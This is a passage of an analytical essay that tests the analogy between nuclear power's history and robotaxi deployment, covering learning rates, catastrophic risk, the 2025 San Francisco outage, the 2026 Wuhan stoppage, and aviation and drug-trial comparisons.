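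Barkenbus's main warning has not come true so far. Waymo opened driverless rides to the public less than three years after the Tempe crash and grew fastest after the Cruise crash. Public wariness did not stop the cars, because a robotaxi company needs only a small minority of willing customers and permission from officials. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found in 2026 that Americans' impression of the company had worsened even as more of them considered using it. Barkenbus could fairly reply that Waymo avoided a backlash by expanding city by city, which is close to the measured pace he recommended, and that Cruise failed after ignoring that approach.

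He said only that a backlash could happen, and it still could. In most of the country, a legislator who banned robotaxis after a terrible crash would anger few voters, because few have ever used one. A ban would be much harder in San Francisco, where many people now depend on them. The effect of such a crash may therefore depend on how many other cities have come to rely on robotaxis by then.

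## Where the comparison breaks down

Barkenbus expected something that had happened to reactors to happen to cars too. The three critical claims and the rival reading rely on the same kind of inference, so it is important to know when such an inference is sound.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse, following the economist John Maynard Keynes, divided any comparison into three parts. The *positive analogy* is what the two things are known to share, and the *negative analogy* is how they are known to differ. The *neutral analogy* is what is known about one thing and may or may not be true of the other. Anyone who uses the history of nuclear power to forecast the future of self-driving cars predicts that something in the neutral analogy, such as a public backlash, will be true of both.

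The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out Hesse's conditions for a good prediction by analogy. The most useful one here is that the shared features must be causally linked to the predicted one. Another is that no known difference may remove an essential part of that cause. Without such conditions, any resemblance would count. For example, "is the same colour as" follows the same logical rules for swans as "is the same length as" does for lines, but that is no reason to conclude that lines of equal length gather in groups as swans do.

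Hesse's causal condition is a little too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and guessed correctly that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. He knew of no cause connecting the twelve properties to this attraction. But he was only proposing an experiment. People who cite nuclear history usually want a government to pass or repeal a law, and for that they need to know the cause.

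Which differences between nuclear power and self-driving cars matter depends on the conclusion being drawn. Nuclear waste is irrelevant to whether a stuck valve can start a disaster, but it is a large part of why people kept opposing reactors for fifty years.

### Unit size and learning

Vogtle's owners spent about $35 billion on two reactors, and the first began operating more than eleven years after it was licensed. Waymo doesn't publish what it pays for a car, but at $100,000 each, $35 billion would buy 350,000 cars.

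*Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization* (Wilson, Grubler and colleagues, 2020) examines whether size makes a difference across energy technologies, from household devices to power stations. It calls small, cheap, repeatable products "granular" and large, indivisible ones "lumpy". The last column shows how much unit size or cost accounts for the variation between technologies.

| Measure | In more granular technologies | Variation explained |
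|---|---|---|
| Fall in cost per doubling of total capacity | Larger | 33% |
| Fall in cost per doubling of the number of units | Larger | 33% |
| Time to grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market | Shorter | 22% |
| Number of parts | Smaller | 77% |
| Working life | Shorter | 80% |

The second row counts units to isolate the gain from experience, because a manufacturer can also cut the cost per megawatt by making each unit bigger. Nuclear power had one of the lowest learning rates in the data, well below zero. The IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, found the same general pattern in a chart of 41 technologies.

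Wilson and colleagues also looked at cost overruns in 350 electricity projects. The risk of an overrun tended to rise with project size for nuclear, hydroelectric and fossil-fuel plants, but to fall for wind and solar farms. A solar farm can be enlarged mostly by adding more of the same panels, while a larger reactor poses a new design problem.

No one has published a learning rate for robotaxi hardware, but the available figures suggest that it is getting cheaper. Waymo's sixth-generation system uses 13 cameras instead of 29. Baidu put the cost of its fifth-generation robotaxi at 480,000 yuan in 2021 and that of its sixth at about 205,000 yuan (roughly $28,000) three years later. If Baidu's total production doubled three times over those years, the cost fell by about 25 percent with each doubling; if production doubled five times, the cost fell by about 16 percent each time. Either rate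 would be ordinary for electronics. Lithium-ion batteries have become about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of the market, whereas American reactors became 115 percent more expensive.

At a 20 percent learning rate, growing from 4,000 cars to 20,000 would cut the hardware cost of each new car by about 40 percent. That would help Waymo less than it seems, because most of its money must be going to engineers, depots, remote staff and other costs, for which nobody outside the company can draw a learning curve. At $100,000 a car, its whole present fleet would have cost about $400 million, a fifth of the $2.05 billion that the Alphabet division containing Waymo lost in a single quarter, according to Hong.

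The lesson about promises applies less to self-driving cars because a car is a much smaller purchase than a reactor. Utilities lost so much because they ordered dozens of large reactors before anyone had finished one. A robotaxi company that finds its cars too expensive can stop buying them within a month.

It also weakens part of the rival reading. Changes in safety rules were so expensive for reactors partly because builders had to tear out finished work while interest accumulated. If NHTSA required another sensor that cost $5,000 a car to fit, Waymo would pay about $20 million for its whole fleet. A strict regulator could still do harm by keeping the cars out of a city, but its rules would be unlikely to make them unaffordable.

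Ordinary cars are the clearest exception to this pattern in Wilson and colleagues' data. They were fairly small and cheap but took decades to spread while roads and cities changed around them. Robotaxis already have the roads, but they need depots, chargers and permission from one city after another. Reactor companies are trying to make nuclear power more granular by designing small reactors that factories can build in series. NuScale planned the first such project in the United States for a group of utilities in Utah and nearby states, but the project collapsed in 2023 after the expected price of its electricity rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

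### The worst case, repair and withdrawal

After Chernobyl, Soviet authorities and their successors moved about 350,000 people off contaminated land, and much of the area around the plant is still closed. A robotaxi that drove into a crowd might kill a dozen people, but it would not force a town to evacuate.

Because of this difference, most of the expected harm from reactors comes from accidents so rare that engineers have to estimate them, while most of the expected harm from cars comes from ordinary crashes that researchers can count. A small fault in a car can kill, as the one-second pause in Uber's software showed, but it will usually cause harm on one street at a time. If Slovic is right that people dread technologies with the potential for catastrophe, robotaxis should provoke less dread than reactors did.

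Hacking could change this, because someone who could send commands to a whole robotaxi fleet could cause far more damage than any single crash. In 2015 two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet while a journalist was driving it on a highway, and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. Nobody is known to have hijacked a robotaxi fleet, and no one can reliably estimate the risk, so in Hesse's terms a robotaxi catastrophe belongs to the neutral analogy.

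Robotaxis are also much quicker to repair. In March 2012, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for a Fukushima-style loss of power, and most took until about the end of 2016 to do so. Waymo updated 3,067 cars for its first school-bus recall in less than two weeks. But speed only helps when engineers understand the fault, and Waymo's quick fixes for how its cars handle closed freeway lanes did not work.

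Robotaxis are easier to withdraw than reactors. A utility that shuts down a reactor has to keep cooling the fuel, guard the site and repay its loans, and somebody else has to generate the electricity. A robotaxi company can park its cars and wait, or move them to another city. If the Atomic Energy Commission had refused the Fermi reactor a licence, it would have wasted a nearly finished plant. San Franciscans took other taxis when California suspended Cruise's permits.

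This weakens the argument that regulators must get the rules right before deployment, because they can correct mistakes about cars afterward, which would have been impractical with reactors. That advantage will shrink if people sell their own cars and come to depend on robotaxis, as Smith and Wansley expect.

### Waste, weapons and what each technology replaces

American power plants have produced about 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel, and the country has no permanent place to put it. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the federal government approved a way to dispose of the waste, and the ban still stands. Reactors can also help a country make bombs. In 1974 India tested its first nuclear device with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

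Waste and weapons gave opponents of nuclear power arguments that no safety record could answer. Robotaxis create no comparable problem. Their cameras record everyone they pass and they threaten drivers' jobs, which may sustain opposition for a long time, but for different reasons. Anyone who predicts that one bad crash would set robotaxis back for decades because accidents did this to reactors is overstating the accidents' effect, since waste and weapons also contributed.

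The two technologies also differ in how they save lives. A reactor that replaces a coal plant saves lives because it produces no smoke, even if its operators are no better at their jobs than the coal plant's, while a robotaxi saves lives only if it drives better than whoever would otherwise have driven.

A reactor also prevents far more deaths than a robotaxi. On Kharecha and Hansen's figures, a large reactor that replaces only coal prevents about 29 deaths per terawatt-hour and produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year, so it prevents about 230 deaths a year. A robotaxi that drives 55,000 miles a year, roughly the annual rate for Waymo's cars in the spring of 2026, would prevent about 0.00055 deaths a year if its death rate were 80 percent below the national rate of 1.26 per 100 million miles. Matching the reactor would take about 420,000 such robotaxis, or about 40,000 if the reactor replaced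 gas.

The 80 percent figure is a guess based on injuries, since the record on deaths is still too short, and a modern coal plant with good filters kills fewer people than the average one. But the calculation gives a rough idea of how many deaths delay can cause. Delaying one reactor by a year could cause more than 200 deaths when the alternative was coal, while keeping all 4,000 of Waymo's cars off the road for a year would cause about two. The rival reading is therefore much weaker for robotaxis today than it was for reactors in 1975, though it would become strong if the fleet grew to hundreds of thousands of cars.

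### San Francisco, December 2025

All these differences depend on treating a fleet as thousands of separate cars, but the cars share software, data connections and remote staff. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on any day. If the breakdowns are independent, about one car stops each day, and the chance of a hundred stopping together is effectively zero. If the cars all depend on one computer system with the same chance of failing, all 1,000 stop about once every three years. Both fleets average one breakdown a day, but only the second could have enough cars stop at once to block a city.

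The power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this can happen without any car malfunctioning. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had programmed the cars to ask for human confirmation in some cases, a precaution from its early days that had worked in smaller power cuts.

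Waymo (2026) later gave California's utilities commission a timeline. San Francisco responded with its own in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also represents the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments. The table combines the two timelines.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars begin to meet dark signals, with few problems |
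| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo blocks it and it arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
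| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the most reports of stuck cars |

A queue can grow very suddenly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. At 19 requests a minute, they more or less keep up. At 25, the backlog grows by five cars a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one will wait 15 minutes. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, adds that delays can cause further delays if the company handles the queue badly. He noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

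Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car eventually drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of them. Ordinary traffic jams caused some of those stops. The city assumes staff had to fetch the car in up to 64 cases. The city identified 42 separate incidents involving self-driving cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes it missed many because its employees were busy.

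The worst failure was Waymo's handling of calls from emergency dispatchers, who phoned its hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One waited for most of a 53-minute call. Waymo had an earlier warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times during an emergency without getting an effective response, and the company acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

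Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden surges in requests and a way to tell its cars when a whole district has lost power. It told the commission that the event raised no safety issue requiring new rules. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that are tested in joint exercises and become more demanding as a fleet grows. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's promises did not convince city supervisors at a hearing in March.

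The city has the better case. Waymo's changes deal with dark traffic signals, but an earthquake could also block roads and cut the mobile networks that connect the cars to their remote staff. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

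### Wuhan, March 2026

Baidu's self-driving cars in Wuhan failed without a power cut. At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Apollo Go cars began to stop in the middle of the road, some of them on expressways. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that a traffic police officer said at least 100 cars stopped. Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city by late 2024, according to Caixin Global (2026), so perhaps a tenth of the fleet was affected. Other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars. Police reported no injuries, but one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

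The cause is still disputed. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) notes that Baidu had still not published an explanation by early September. Police blamed a "system failure". A column on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers and followed a rule to stop where they were. Carscoops reports an unnamed source's claim that Baidu's engineers sent a command telling the cars to stop and collect data. In the last two accounts the cars stopped as instructed, and the mistake was to assume that stopping is always safe, when it is usually safe for one car on a quiet street but not for a hundred cars on fast roads at night.

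The Chinese government reacted much more strongly than California's did. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. Ministries called in city officials and told local governments to review their own programmes, according to The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The government also stopped issuing new licences. Without them, no company could add cars or enter another city, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*.

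Both reports relied on unnamed sources, but San Vicente (2026) confirms in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* that China began authorising robotaxis again in July. Apollo Go returned to three of Wuhan's outer districts at the start of August. A draft national standard finished in June would require a car to cope by itself when its connection is poor or remote help fails.

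China's response shows that a government can withdraw robotaxis far more easily than reactors. It also shows that one company's failure can stop its competitors from growing, just as Chernobyl held back reactor builders who had nothing to do with the Soviet design. So the American pattern, in which Waymo grew while Uber and Cruise left, is not a general rule.

The nuclear industry has also had faults that affected several reactors at once. France's reactors share a few standard designs. In late 2021, inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one reactor's emergency cooling system, and the state utility had to shut about a dozen reactors to check for the same problem. In 2022, French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years. Robotaxi companies have taken standardisation much further, since every car in a fleet may run the same program.

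Wilson and colleagues warn that large numbers of small units create coordination and security problems. A company can reduce these problems by sending each update to a few cars first, keeping spare remote staff, and making sure each car can at least leave the traffic lane without help. Each measure costs money every day but helps on perhaps one day in a thousand, so a company might neglect it and a regulator might have to require it.

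### Aviation and drug trials

For several purposes, other technologies are better comparisons for robotaxis than nuclear power is. Airliners are built in series, fly millions of trips and crash often enough for investigators to learn from each accident, so Bauranov draws on aviation for his reporting system.

Aviation also offers a model for gradually expanding where self-driving cars may operate. American rules once kept most twin-engine airliners within an hour's flight of an airport, in case an engine failed. From 1985 regulators let some airlines fly up to two hours away, and from 1988 up to three, if their engines had failed rarely enough in service. A robotaxi company could similarly earn permission to drive on freeways or in snow through its record on easier roads. A nuclear plant's owner can't expand in stages like this, because it has to build the whole plant before learning much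 about it.

The Boeing 737 MAX is probably the best precedent for a dangerous software fault across a fleet. Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days of its second crash in March 2019, and the American ban lasted twenty months. But an airliner has trained pilots on board and flies in controlled airspace. Most of the people protected by aviation safety rules are also passengers who bought a ticket, while pedestrians never agreed to share the road with robotaxis.

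Drug trials are a better model of proof than aviation or nuclear power. A company usually tries a new drug on a few dozen volunteers, then on a few hundred patients, and then on several hundred to several thousand. In the later stages, it normally assigns patients at random to get the drug or not, and compares the two groups. It has to show a benefit before it can sell the drug. Drug regulators also face the dilemma that Kalra and Groves describe, because patients die while a good drug waits for approval.

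Robotaxi companies could run randomized comparisons with human drivers. Since 2025, Uber has sent both Waymo cars and human drivers to customers in Austin and Atlanta. If it assigned similar trips to one or the other at random, researchers could compare robotaxis with professional drivers on the same streets. They would need many millions of miles of driving to get a clear answer about injuries.

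Even a good trial can miss a rare or delayed harm. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a longer trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Unlike a pill, a robotaxi's software keeps changing after approval. Drug trials also offer no help with shared failures, because one patient's bad reaction does not harm other patients, while a robotaxi failure can block an ambulance.

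Aviation is the best of the three comparisons for how to run and correct a fleet, and drug trials are the best for how to judge whether the fleet does any good. Nuclear history is more useful for understanding what happens when an industry grows faster than its knowledge, and how one event can disable several backup systems at once. The table applies Hesse's test to the four arguments about nuclear history.

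| Argument | Shared cause | Main difference | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises outran engineering | Companies win money and customers with forecasts that nobody can yet check | Utilities committed billions before the first results; a robotaxi company can add cars gradually | Distrust of plans to grow several-fold before results from the last expansion are in |
| Small details cause large failures | Parts that work as designed combine badly, and one event can disable a system and its backup | Most faults in cars hurt few people, and a company can often correct them within weeks | The need to test what all the cars share, especially remote help, data connections and updates |
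| Regulators were too weak | Regulators depend on companies for the facts | A government can take cars off the road quickly and cheaply | Compulsory reporting, and emergency plans that grow with the fleet |
| Fear and heavy regulation cost lives | The new technology replaces a familiar one whose victims get little attention | One reactor could replace a whole coal plant; today's robotaxis replace very little driving, and new rules add little to their cost | A cost of delay that is small now but would be large for a fleet of hundreds of thousands, if the cars prevent deaths as well as injuries |
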